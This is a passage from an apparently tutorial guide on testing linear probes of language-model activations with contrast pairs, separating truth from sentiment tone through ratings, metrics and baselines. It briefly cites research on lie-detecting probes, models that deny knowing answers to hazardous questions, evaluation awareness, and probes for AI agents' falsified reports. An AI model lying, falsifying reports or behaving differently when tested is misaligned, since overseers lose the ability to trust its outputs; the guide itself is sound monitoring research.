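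Some opinions contain no obvious sentiment word. *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* (2024) rewrites a sentence about buttons that "worked exactly one time before breaking" as one about buttons that "worked exactly as described". ChatGPT failed to fully reverse the original sentence under either of two prompts, although it could negate individual words. A test set with a few such pairs covers sentiment that the reader has to infer.

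Reviews that discuss several features of a product need extra care. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026) describe edits that should reverse the opinion of one feature and leave the others alone. Changing the description of a trackpad from "nice and smooth" to "poor and smooth" fails because the new description is both positive and negative. They suggest rewriting the whole phrase instead of swapping one word, for example by changing "lasts all day" to "drains quickly" for a battery.

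### Why the opposition should be strong

Strong wording makes a small dependence on sentiment visible. In the two-feature model, the score of a statement was t|u|² + r·s|v|², where t is its truth, s its tone and r the correlation between them in the training data. Suppose that stronger wording multiplies the tone by k:

score = t|u|² + k·r·s|v|²

With |u| = 1, |v| = 2 and a weak correlation of r = 0.1, the score is t + 0.4k·s. At ordinary strength (k = 1), a true but gloomy statement scores 0.6, and the probe classifies it correctly. At k = 3 it scores −0.2, and the probe gets it wrong. So a probe can pass a test with mild sentiment and fail one with strong sentiment, even though its weight on tone is the same in both.

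You also need fewer pairs when their sentiment is strongly opposed. The gap between the warm and grim versions of a statement is 0.8 at ordinary strength and 2.4 at k = 3. If other differences make these gaps vary with a standard deviation of 2, the average over n pairs has a standard error of 2/√n. For the average gap to reach three standard errors, you need 57 pairs at ordinary strength but 7 at k = 3.

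Strongly opposed pairs also make a negative result informative. If swapping "glorious" for "revolting" leaves the score unchanged, the probe probably gives little weight to tone. But this inference requires evidence that the activation encodes the difference in sentiment. The simplest test is to fit a sentiment direction on other texts, at the same layer and token, and check that it separates the warm versions from the grim ones. If it doesn't, the truth probe may have passed only because the activation didn't encode that difference.

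Both sentences in a pair should express about equally strong sentiment. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) shows a language model how to reverse sentiment by pairing "I love this movie" with "I dislike this movie". "Dislike" is much weaker than "love", so a probe that tracks emotional intensity would also separate the two sentences. "Hate" would be a better match. Adding "not" causes the same problem, since "not wonderful" is much milder than "awful".

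### What strong wording costs, and graded versions

Extreme words change more than sentiment. "The revolting Danube" is an unusual phrase, so a probe that tracks likelihood may give it a low score whether or not it also tracks sentiment. Strongly negative words also shift the topic towards disease, crime and war, and writers tend to add intensifiers, which make the text longer. If a probe was trained on encyclopaedia sentences, its training data may have included nothing like these texts, and its scores on them may be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

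One remedy is to write each statement at several strengths of sentiment, using one adjective in each version so that the word count stays the same. The last two columns show how the scores of two idealised probes would change relative to the neutral version.

| Strength | Start of the sentence | Change if the probe reads tone | Change if it reacts to odd wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong warm | The glorious Danube | +3 | −2 |
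| Medium warm | The lovely Danube | +2 | −1 |
| Mild warm | The pleasant Danube | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | The European Danube | 0 | 0 |
| Mild grim | The drab Danube | −1 | 0 |
| Medium grim | The ugly Danube | −2 | −1 |
| Strong grim | The revolting Danube | −3 | −2 |

A probe that responds to tone gives a slope, while one that responds to odd wording gives a hump with its peak in the middle. With only "lovely" and "revolting", you couldn't tell the two probes apart, because both would score the grim version lower. Real results will often mix the two patterns. A control sentence that is true and odd but has no sentiment, such as "The six-lettered Danube flows through Vienna", helps separate them.

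Graded versions also show whether a failure matters. If the score changes only at the strongest level, the probe may be usable on encyclopaedia text but useless on angry complaints. It is best to write the strong versions first, because they are the most likely to reveal a problem. The milder ones then show how far the problem extends.

### Checks before you score the probe

People other than the writer of a pair should rate both features, because the writer is a poor judge of them. *Using AI to replicate human experimental results* (2025), a study of verbs of motion, is a good model for the tone ratings. In the study, 46 native English speakers rated the emotional tone of short sentences on a slider from 1 to 9. The sentences came in pairs of equal length, such as "the birds flew by" and "the months flew by". Each person saw only one sentence from a pair, which prevents people from noticing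 the contrast and exaggerating it.

For a crossed design, a second group should judge the target concept, with each person again seeing only one version of a pair. A reasonable rule is to keep a pair only if its tone ratings differ by at least four points and the second group gives both versions the same truth label. If "The revolting Danube flows through Vienna" gets many more "false" answers than the neutral sentence, the adjective has changed the claim and the pair should be removed.

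Length and vocabulary are easier to check. Length can be checked by counting tokens with the model's own tokenizer, since two adjectives of similar length may split into different numbers of tokens and shift the position of everything after them. Vocabulary can be checked by training a simple word-counting classifier to predict the target concept from some of the test sentences and scoring it on the rest. In the river design, no word should help the classifier, so if it does well, the vocabulary still contains information about the concept.

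Likelihood can be checked by running each text through the model that the probe reads and adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. The averages for warm and grim versions should be close, and matching them usually takes trying several adjectives. For a truth probe, the key word should also be checked separately. "Vienna" should be more likely than "Madrid" by about the same margin after "The revolting Danube flows through" as after "The glorious Danube flows through". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its own truth probes may track coherence or likelihood, especially on false statements that sound plausible.

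That paper also checked whether its truth probe worked in a chat format, because it had trained the probe on plain text but used chat conversations in its experiments. It first tested the probe on ordinary true and false statements in the chat format. The probe's direction still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on Qwen 3 8B. But all the scores had shifted by a constant, so a fixed cut-off from plain text would have misclassified many statements.

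The probe should read the same token in every version, normally the final full stop. If a sentiment word comes last in one template and early in another, results for the two templates should be reported separately.

Finally, it helps to write several templates and keep some for the final score. "The glorious Danube flows through Vienna" and "Vienna lies on the glorious Danube" make the same claim in different structures, so you can use the first while you adjust the adjectives and save the second for the final score. A hundred sentences from one template provide much less evidence than a hundred written independently, because they may all succeed or fail for the same reason. Gardner and colleagues allow looking at a model's answers on a few early examples to learn which kinds of edit are worth the time, but not while writing the actual test.

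### Perfect separation can come from the wrong contrast

The pairs need human ratings even if a probe separates their halves perfectly, because perfect separation only shows that the halves differ in some consistent way. "I love this film" and "I hate this film" differ in sentiment, but "I love this film" and "The film lasts two hours" also differ in emotional intensity and in whether the text gives an opinion. A probe could perfectly separate pairs like the second using any of these three differences.

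This mistake occurred in the dataset for *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), which covers 17 concepts with about 250 pairs each. In each pair, one text was meant to express the concept and the other to lack it. When 31 people rated 180 of the pairs, 119 passed. None of the ten rated pairs for "moral valence" passed, because the supposedly neutral texts described morally bad acts. Causation and deception had a similar problem, with about 63 percent of ratings favourable.

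The probe results did not show this. Henry notes that a probe separates pairs of opposites perfectly, and that the three affected directions were as stable as the others. They represented a contrast between two extremes instead of the presence of a concept. A contrast between extremes suits a test of strongly opposed sentiment, but the same pairs would be wrong for a probe meant to detect whether a text expresses any feeling. You can use the neutral version in the graded set to check which contrast you have. Its score should fall between the extremes if the direction captures sentiment, and at one end if it captures intensity.

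Henry also found that about 72 percent of the pairs for one concept, data exfiltration, had their labels swapped. The paper's main measure is the distance between the average activations of the two halves. Swapping 72 percent of the labels would shrink that distance to about 44 percent of its correct size but could not make it negative. Anyone who read twenty of the pairs would have noticed the swapped labels at once.

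### The edited film reviews

The best-known test data of this kind are two sets of edited reviews from IMDb, a film website. They date from 2019 and 2020 and remain useful mainly as a record of how people made such edits and how classifiers of the time handled them.

For the first set, Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two crowd workers and asked them to reverse its sentiment while keeping it coherent. Each edit took about five minutes and paid 65 cents. The researchers read every edit over four weeks and rejected about 2 percent, mostly because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. They ended up with 2,440 edited reviews, 488 of them for testing.

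There was rarely one obvious way to revise a review. Both workers changed only about a quarter of the positions that at least one of them changed. The overlap was 42 percent in reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16 percent in the longest reviews, which is a good reason to prefer short texts.

Gardner and colleagues then had three experts edit the same 488 test reviews, plus 100 others, for the second set. This took about 70 hours including checks, or roughly seven minutes per review. In one edit, a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end" became "extremely amused" and "quite happy". The researchers preferred experts to crowd workers because it is hard to explain to outsiders what a dataset is supposed to test.

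| Classifier and training data | Edited by | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, 1,700 reviews | crowd | 80.0 | 51.0 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,700 reviews | crowd | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Bi-LSTM, 1,700 reviews | crowd | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| ELMo with LSTM, 1,700 reviews | crowd | 81.9 | 66.7 |
| BERT, 1,700 reviews | crowd | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| Linear classifier, 19,000 reviews | crowd | 87.8 | 60.9 |
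| BERT, 19,000 reviews | crowd | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| BERT, as tested by Gardner and colleagues | experts | 93.8 | 84.2 |

Naive Bayes is another word-counting method, the Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that processes text in both directions, and ELMo and BERT were pretrained on large amounts of other text. Pretraining helped far more than additional reviews did. The linear classifier, when trained on eleven times as many reviews, still got only 61 percent of the edited reviews right.

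Expert edits appear to have been harder for BERT, with a drop of 9.6 points compared with 4.9 in the last two rows. The comparison is rough because the two BERT models may not have had identical training.

A linear classifier trained on the edited reviews showed the reverse, getting 91 percent of other edited reviews right but only 58 percent of the originals. Each version contains its own misleading patterns. In another test, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the original reviews and trained on the remaining text, which people had judged compatible with either sentiment. The linear classifier still got 58 percent of complete reviews right, so the remaining text carried some information about the label.

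Gardner and colleagues also found that BERT got both versions of a review right 77.8 percent of the time. Combined with the accuracies in the table, this means it almost never got both wrong, so it got exactly one right for about 22 percent of the reviews. Since the two versions have opposite labels, BERT must have given both the same label in those cases, even though the experts had reversed the opinion. That fits a classifier that relies on words the experts left unchanged.

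The edits also left traces, and a BERT model trained to tell original reviews from edited ones was right 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If all your positive texts are originals and all your negative texts are edits, a probe can pass the test by detecting the editing rather than the sentiment. You can avoid this by editing some texts from positive to negative and others from negative to positive, or by writing both texts in each pair from scratch.

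### Letting a language model write the edits

Editing by hand is slow at seven minutes per review, so many researchers now ask a language model for the smallest change that would reverse the sentiment. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) includes such a prompt in its appendix. The prompt's example changes a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to one that was "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This clearly reverses the sentiment, but it also shortens the sentence from eleven words to eight and removes the mention of the audience.

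Models can also fail by changing too little. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, looked for the cause inside GPT-2 and other models. They gave a model a positive sentence, such as "This movie is good", and asked it to complete the negative version. Certain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, made the model more likely to repeat "good". Other components combined the label "Negative" with the original word to produce its opposite. When the first effect was stronger, the sentence kept its original sentiment. Adjusting a few heads made successful reversals more common without making the edits larger.

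*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) measured how often language models succeed when asked directly to reverse the sentiment of a film review. An edit counted as a success if it changed the label given by a BERT classifier. OLMo2-7B succeeded in 58.5 percent of its edits, Qwen3-32B in 68.4 percent and Llama 3.3 70B in 92.4 percent. When the models got feedback on their failed edits and tried again, the success rates rose to between 96 and 100 percent.

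That loop suits its purpose of explaining the classifier's decisions, but it is a bad way to build a contrast set. It stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes, whether or not a reader would agree that the opinion has changed. If you used the probe itself in the loop, you would collect the edits that the probe handles correctly.

Readers often don't agree that an edit has reversed a text's sentiment. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to label texts that five language models had edited with two prompting methods. For sentences from film reviews, people agreed that the sentiment had been reversed in 42 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and method. Language models were unreliable substitutes for these people, and even the best judge model differed from them by 22.78 percentage points on average. Judges did best when they came from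 a different model family than the model that wrote the edits and had no special training on the dataset. Models with that training classified unedited examples most accurately but often agreed poorly with people about the edited ones.

Model judges can also be too generous. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), people scored the clarity of the reversals at 0.79, while a language model scored it at 0.98. The editing model also often translated mixed-language messages into English or rewrote them in standard Swahili, so the original and the edit differed in dialect as well as sentiment.

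Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that very small edits lead to simplistic changes, so their system rewrites more freely to produce more natural and varied text. This seems sensible for training data, but in a test every additional change is another possible explanation of the result. Freer rewrites are therefore better kept as a separate set alongside the close pairs.

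Most of these figures come from models well behind the best ones of late 2026, so current models probably fail less often. They are also good at proposing difficult examples. In *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026), an AI agent writes texts that resemble the positive examples on the surface but lack the suspected concept. For sentiment, such a text could be a review full of positive words by someone who disliked the film.

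Von Klinski and colleagues combined this with human review. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions for each character, studied where a model failed to play the part, and tried again. It used the models' answers and never the probes' scores, so the questions weren't selected to fool a probe. A second model filtered the results, and the first author then checked by hand that every remaining answer was right for its character and every truth label was correct.

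Human review catches bad pairs, but it can't remove a style that all the pairs share. Fourteen language models generated Henry's dataset, and Henry acknowledges that the pairs may reflect how such models express a contrast instead of the concept itself. Henry describes a test with human-written pairs but hasn't run it. Even a few dozen human-written pairs in a test set would show whether a probe scores them differently from the model-written ones.

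## Score the probe on the pairs

Once the pairs have passed their checks, you can score the probe on them. By then you should have chosen its layer, token, sign and cut-off using other data. Otherwise it's easy to end up choosing whichever settings look best on the pairs.

### Fix the layer and token first

Whether a probe passes can depend on the choice of layer. In the game with allies and rivals, Jayabahu fitted a probe at every layer. Whenever the ally-trained probe at the last layer ranked the true bit in reverse, the one at some earlier layer ranked it perfectly. Anyone who scanned the layers on the rival conversations and reported only the best one would have missed the inversion.

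Picking the best-scoring layer also inflates the score of a useless probe. With 40 true and 40 false texts, its AUROC has a standard error of about 0.065, so the best of 32 independent layers would average about 0.63. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found both problems in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The studies report the largest |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers, which discards the sign, so a perfectly inverted probe gets the same score as a perfect one. The best layer was also unstable, moving across 26 percent of the layers in a typical case and 83 percent in the worst when Noël resampled the test items.

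Von Klinski and colleagues held out some of each probe's training data and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on the held-out data. This rule is sensible, but if a confounding feature makes the training data easy to separate, a very early layer may already score perfectly based on surface wording. The rule selected layers 4 and 5 for two of their eight probes, and they used a separate dataset to choose later layers for those two.

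A simpler option is to use the middle layer of every model. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Lies* and labelled results from any layer they picked afterwards as "post hoc". On Qwen2.5-72B, one of their lie-detecting directions had an average AUROC of 0.453 at the middle layer and 0.852 at a later layer picked after seeing the results. It's still worth plotting every layer and marking the one chosen in advance.

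The token needs a definition that works across models. Jayabahu points out that "three tokens before the answer" can be a different kind of token in Llama and Gemma because their chat formats put different markers there.

### What to compute

Four measures cover most of what you need to know about a probe's scores in a crossed design.

The AUROC within each tone compares true warm texts with false warm ones, and true grim texts with false grim ones. Tone is constant in each comparison, so a probe that detects only tone scores 0.5. A high AUROC in both tones therefore rules out tone as the whole explanation.

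The AUROC on conflict cases compares true grim texts with false warm ones. A value above 0.5 means that truth affects the probe's score more than tone does, at least for wording this strong. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) makes the same kind of comparison between harmless comments that mention an identity group and toxic comments that don't. It keeps this comparison separate because a pooled AUROC can hide mistakes in it.

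The share of pairs in which both halves are right depends on the cut-off as well as the ranking. When the halves differ only in tone, a probe that tracks tone labels every warm half true and every grim half false, so it gets exactly one half of each pair right. Its accuracy is 50 percent, the same as random guessing, but it gets no complete pairs right, while random guessing gets 25 percent of them.

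The share of pairs the probe gets fully right needs to be read alongside its accuracy on single examples. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, show that a classifier with accuracy α can get anywhere from 2α − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to α of its pairs fully right. At 80 percent accuracy, the range is 60 to 80 percent. They reanalysed two similar results from Gardner and colleagues, in which a grammar parser got 17.3 percent of its pairs right and a reading-comprehension model got 17.6 percent. But the parser was right on 55.3 percent of single examples and the reading model on only 40.1 percent. If their errors had been scattered at random, the parser would have got about 31 percent of its pairs right and the reading model about 16 percent.

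The parser did far worse on pairs than its accuracy suggests. It had to decide, for example, that "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency", while "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". Gardner and colleagues found that it nearly always made the same choice whatever the phrase contained. A classifier that ignores the part of the text that changed typically has decent accuracy but gets both examples right in few pairs.

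The last measure splits the score into separate effects. Let TW, TG, FW and FG be the mean scores of the four cells, with T or F for true or false and W or G for warm or grim:

truth effect = ½[(TW − FW) + (TG − FG)]

tone effect = ½[(TW − TG) + (FW − FG)]

interaction = (TW − FW) − (TG − FG)

The interaction is the truth gap among warm texts minus the truth gap among grim ones. It can reveal a failure that doesn't show up in the conflict cases. Suppose the means are TW = 2, TG = 0, FW = −2 and FG = 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each cell. The truth effect is 2, the tone effect is 0, and the AUROC on conflict cases is high, at 0.92. But the interaction is 4, because the probe separates true from false only in warm texts, and its AUROC among grim texts is 0.5.

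Doubling every number in θ doubles all three effects without changing any ranking. Dividing the effects by the standard deviation of the scores within a cell makes them comparable across probes.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A truth probe has the following mean scores, with a standard deviation of 1 in each cell:

| | Warm | Grim |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2.6 | 0.4 |
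| False | −0.2 | −2.4 |

The truth effect is ½(2.8 + 2.8) = 2.8, the tone effect is ½(2.2 + 2.2) = 2.2, and the interaction is 2.8 − 2.8 = 0.

If the scores in each cell follow a bell curve, the means also determine the AUROC. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2, so for two cells whose means are a distance g apart,

AUROC = Φ(g/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses the same formula in reverse to turn a measured AUROC into a distance between classes.

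| Comparison | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| True warm against false warm | 2.8 | 0.98 |
| True grim against false grim | 2.8 | 0.98 |
| True warm against false grim | 5.0 | above 0.999 |
| True grim against false warm (conflict cases) | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| All true against all false, equal cells | | 0.90 |

The pooled figure of 0.90 is the average of the four above it and depends on the mix of texts. If tone agreed with truth in 95 percent of the data, as in the earlier example with r = 0.9, the same probe would have a pooled AUROC of 0.997.

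With a cut-off at 0, the probe correctly classifies more than 99 percent of true warm texts and 99 percent of false grim ones, but only 66 percent of true grim texts and 58 percent of false warm ones. Its overall accuracy is 81 percent. It classifies both texts correctly in 61 to 62 percent of the pairs, the lowest share possible at that accuracy, because nearly all of its errors are on the text in each pair whose tone conflicts with its truth.

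This probe's output depends on truth and almost as much on tone. It doesn't capture only tone, since a probe that did would score 0.5 within each tone. You could use it to rank statements written in a similar tone, such as encyclopaedia sentences, but not to compare a cheerful advertisement with an angry complaint.

The 0.66 also depends on how strong the wording is. If the tone effect grows in proportion to that strength, wording 27 percent stronger would lower the AUROC on conflict cases to 0.5. It helps to report the figure with people's ratings of the sentiment.

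### Patterns and their readings

| AUROC within each tone | AUROC on conflict cases | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Tone has little effect at this strength. The probe reads truth or a feature you haven't tested. |
| High | About 0.5 | The probe reads both, and their effects cancel. |
| Above 0.5 | Well below 0.5 | The probe reads both, and tone has the larger effect. |
| About 0.5 | Near 0 | The probe reads tone, or something that goes with it. |
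| About 0.5 | About 0.5 | The probe reads neither in these texts. |
| High in one tone, about 0.5 in the other | Varies | Truth and tone interact, and the probe works in one tone only. |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | The probe reads truth with the wrong sign. |
| High | High, but accuracy is poor | The ranking is good and the cut-off is in the wrong place. |

In the last pattern, all the scores move up or down together, as they did for the truth probe in the chat format. Al Zami and colleagues saw an extreme case on a dataset in which a model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests had shown that it knows them. One probe ranked these lies well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but when its cut-off was set to flag 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies.

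You can recognise a shift by comparing the average score over all four cells with the average on ordinary texts. It's also the easiest fault to correct, because if the new texts all shift by the same amount, you only need a new cut-off. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) uses additional measures to detect shifts, because scores for one group of texts can shift without changing the order enough to affect an AUROC.

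A probe can also miss many cases without any shift. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of these reports at a cut-off that allowed 2 percent false alarms, but only 18.9 percent at one that allowed 1 percent. A strict cut-off depends on the few highest-scoring harmless examples, which hardly affect the AUROC.

### Why 0.05 is more informative than 0.5

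A probe with an AUROC of 0.05 on conflict cases would score 0.95 with its sign reversed, so its scores must depend on something that differs between the two groups. Since tone and truth are exact opposites in these cases, the probe's AUROC for tone is 0.95.

A value of 0.5 can have many causes. The effects of truth and tone may cancel, as they would in the worked example with stronger wording. The activation may contain neither feature at that token. The probe may rank half the topics correctly and the other half in reverse. The AUROC within each tone and the results for each topic help distinguish these cases.

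A score of 0.05 is more informative than a score of 0.5, especially when the test set is small. With 40 texts of each kind, 0.05 is about seven standard errors from chance. A score of 0.5 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.37 to 0.63, so it doesn't show that the probe is useless.

### Random directions

The standard error above assumes that a meaningless probe scores close to 0.5, but Roger's untrained probes did much better than chance on some easy datasets. To get a baseline for each of their directions, Al Zami and colleagues therefore scored 1,000 random directions on the same texts and took the middle 95 percent of the scores. On the dataset of denied knowledge, the top of this range was 0.926.

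The range is so wide because activations vary much more along some axes than along others. If one of the high-variance axes separates the two classes, nearly every random direction partly aligns with it and so separates them too. The range extends about as far below 0.5 as above it because a random direction is as likely as its opposite. On such a dataset, an AUROC of 0.10 still shows that the classes differ systematically, but not that the probe learned anything in particular.

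Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", some of which were lies and some honest. The range of scores from random directions now reached 0.733. Three directions built from role-played honest and deceptive characters scored between 0.71 and 0.72. Without the random directions for comparison, most people would have taken those scores as modest evidence that the three directions could detect lies.

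For a direction built from contrast pairs, a stricter baseline keeps everything except the meaning of the pairs. Noël averages the pair differences after giving each one a random sign:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

This direction comes from the same texts, and its layer is chosen the same way, but the signs no longer indicate which half contained the test announcement. Such directions scored between 70 and 116 percent as high as the published evaluation-awareness results that Noël re-examined, so some of the published scores are no better than the baseline.

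### A classifier that sees only the words

A word-only classifier, trained on the same examples as the probe and scored on the same pairs, shows how much of the probe's score the text alone could explain. Tsatsos made this comparison for probes that detect harmful requests, replacing the activations with counts of words or short strings of letters, and found that the probes' lead over the text classifiers depended heavily on the test set.

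On contrast pairs, comparing the probe with the classifier is most useful cell by cell. If the classifier learned from its training data that "glorious" goes with true statements, it will score well when tone and truth agree and badly on conflict cases. A probe with the same pattern in all four cells may only be detecting words. If the probe scores above 0.5 on conflict cases where the classifier scores below 0.5, the probe must use information that word counts don't capture.

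Noël ran the earlier vocabulary check on 400 prompts that researchers had used to measure evaluation awareness. A classifier trained only on word counts from part of the test set predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.993. The most useful words included "choice" and "would" for the tests and "write" and "me" for ordinary requests. Noël notes that this doesn't make the word counts better than the probes, because the classifier had seen labels from the test set and the probes hadn't. But a high score on those prompts is weak evidence for any particular concept.

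### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

A probe with thousands of parameters can memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. They define "selectivity" as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

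| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved nearly all of its accuracy by memorising. Measuring selectivity also changed which of ELMo's layers looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

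For a truth probe, you could give each city a random label, apply it to every sentence that mentions the city, and train a second probe on these labels. If the second probe does almost as well as the truth probe on new sentences about the same cities, the truth probe may have memorised cities. Each city needs a single label because, if you shuffle labels sentence by sentence, the training labels don't predict the labels on new sentences, and the second probe will score near chance however much it has memorised.

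*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this method because the control task is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels drops substantially when the probe uses activations from an untrained model. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, so it doesn't measure either one alone.

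Selectivity has a more basic limit for contrast pairs, because it doesn't show whether a probe tracks truth or tone. A probe that tracks tone might score 0.95 on the truth labels and 0.5 on random ones, which would make it highly selective, and still be wrong on every case where tone and truth conflict.

Shuffling labels within groups fits the problem better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from a model's activations, and some positions in the text had higher success rates than others. Its control shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between the activations and success. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another.

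To adapt this to tone, you can shuffle the truth labels among the warm training examples and, separately, among the grim ones. Most warm examples are still labeled true, but which ones is now random. A probe trained on these labels can learn tone and hardly anything else. Its four cell means show how a probe that tracks tone scores your pairs, which is more useful than a theoretical value of 0.5 or 0.

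### Uncertainty when texts come in pairs

The two halves of a pair share a statement, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes differences within pairs more precise than differences between unrelated texts. If the scores in each cell have a standard deviation of 1 and the two halves have a correlation of ρ, their difference has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)). This is 0.63 at ρ = 0.8, compared with 1.41 for unrelated texts (ρ = 0). With 50 pairs, the standard error of the tone effect is 0.09, compared with 0.20 for 50 pairs of unrelated texts.

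You can use the bootstrap to get an interval for any of the measures. You draw pairs at random with replacement until you have as many as you started with, then compute the measure. After you repeat this 1,000 times, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read bar charts, resamples the differences within pairs this way instead of resampling the two conditions separately. It also reports the share of pairs that move in the expected direction, which shows whether a few extreme pairs produced the average.

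In a crossed design, the unit to draw is larger than a pair. The eight sentences about the Danube and the Manzanares share two rivers and two cities, so they should stay together as one block.

Shared templates also reduce the evidence, and you can estimate by how much. If the results within a template correlate at ρ and each template has m pairs, then n pairs are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

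independent ones. For 100 pairs from five templates with ρ = 0.3, that is 100/6.7, or about 15, and the true standard error is 2.6 times the naive one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which make this correction from the data. They range from treating each group as a single observation, if everything in it gives the same result, to treating every item as independent. With only five templates, even a clustered error is unreliable. It's better to report each template separately and see whether the conflict cases fall on the same side of 0.5 in all of them.

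The probe's direction also depends much more on the wording of the prompts that built it than on the items. Noël made 36 versions of an evaluation-awareness direction for each model by combining six descriptions of a test with six descriptions of ordinary use. Two directions from the same wording but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different wordings averaged 0.37. Across four models, changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation between the score and model size from −0.82 to +0.94. More test items would hardly have helped, so it is better to rebuild the probe under several wordings before writing more pairs in the same one.

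Cross-validation also makes intervals too narrow. Tsatsos sorted prompts into eight groups, keeping "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" in the same group so that they were never split between training and test data. Tsatsos then tested on each group once, using a probe trained on the other seven. Any two of these probes shared six training groups, so their scores were not independent, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals understate the uncertainty by an unknown amount.

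Two probes can be compared by scoring both on the same resampled texts and taking the difference. On the identical denials, Al Zami and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.793 for one direction (interval 0.728 to 0.852) and 0.779 for an ordinary trained probe. The interval for the difference ran from −0.018 to 0.044, half as wide as the interval for the first score. It includes zero, so the results on those texts are no reason to prefer either one.

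## Test a direction trained to read sentiment

A film review can use cheerful words, recommend the film, describe happy events and express joy. In most training data these four features go together, so a direction that separates positive reviews from negative ones could represent any of them. Much of the evidence on what such directions represent goes back to *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), which fitted directions to adjectives.

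### A direction fitted to adjectives

The training texts were toy reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". In each review, the adjective and the verb were either both positive or both negative. Tigges and colleagues used 85 adjectives, kept 30 for testing, and read the activation over the adjective. Most of their experiments used GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

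Besides the difference of means, logistic regression and the first principal component, they used k-means and distributed alignment search (DAS) to fit directions. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using labels and takes the line between the cluster centres. DAS swaps the values of a positive and a negative prompt along a candidate direction, and adjusts the direction until the swap changes the model's predicted next word as much as possible.

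The first three methods agreed closely in GPT2-small, but the DAS and k-means directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.73. Agreement was weaker in some other models, with a similarity of 0.46 between logistic regression and k-means in Gemma-2B and only 0.30 between DAS and k-means in StableLM-3B. These directions still overlap, but they are harder to see as noisy copies of a single direction.

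The k-means direction from GPT2-small classified all the held-out adjectives correctly at layers 0 to 9 and all the verbs correctly at layers 1 to 11, although it was fitted without any verbs. It was less accurate on "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination. The traveller felt very", scoring 84 percent at the best layer and between 50 and 79 percent at nearly all the others. These sentences describe a character's mood, not an opinion of a film, so the lower accuracy may be an early sign that mood and opinion are partly separate features.

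Tigges and colleagues also scored ordinary web text at the first layer. The sign of the score matched GPT-4's label for 81 to 91 percent of the words with the most extreme scores, depending on the fitting method. The paper's examples include phrases with "cancer", "migraine", "Walt Disney World" and "Bashar Assad". None of these phrases states an opinion, so the direction seems to capture the associations of single words at this layer.

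### Negation changes the score in later layers

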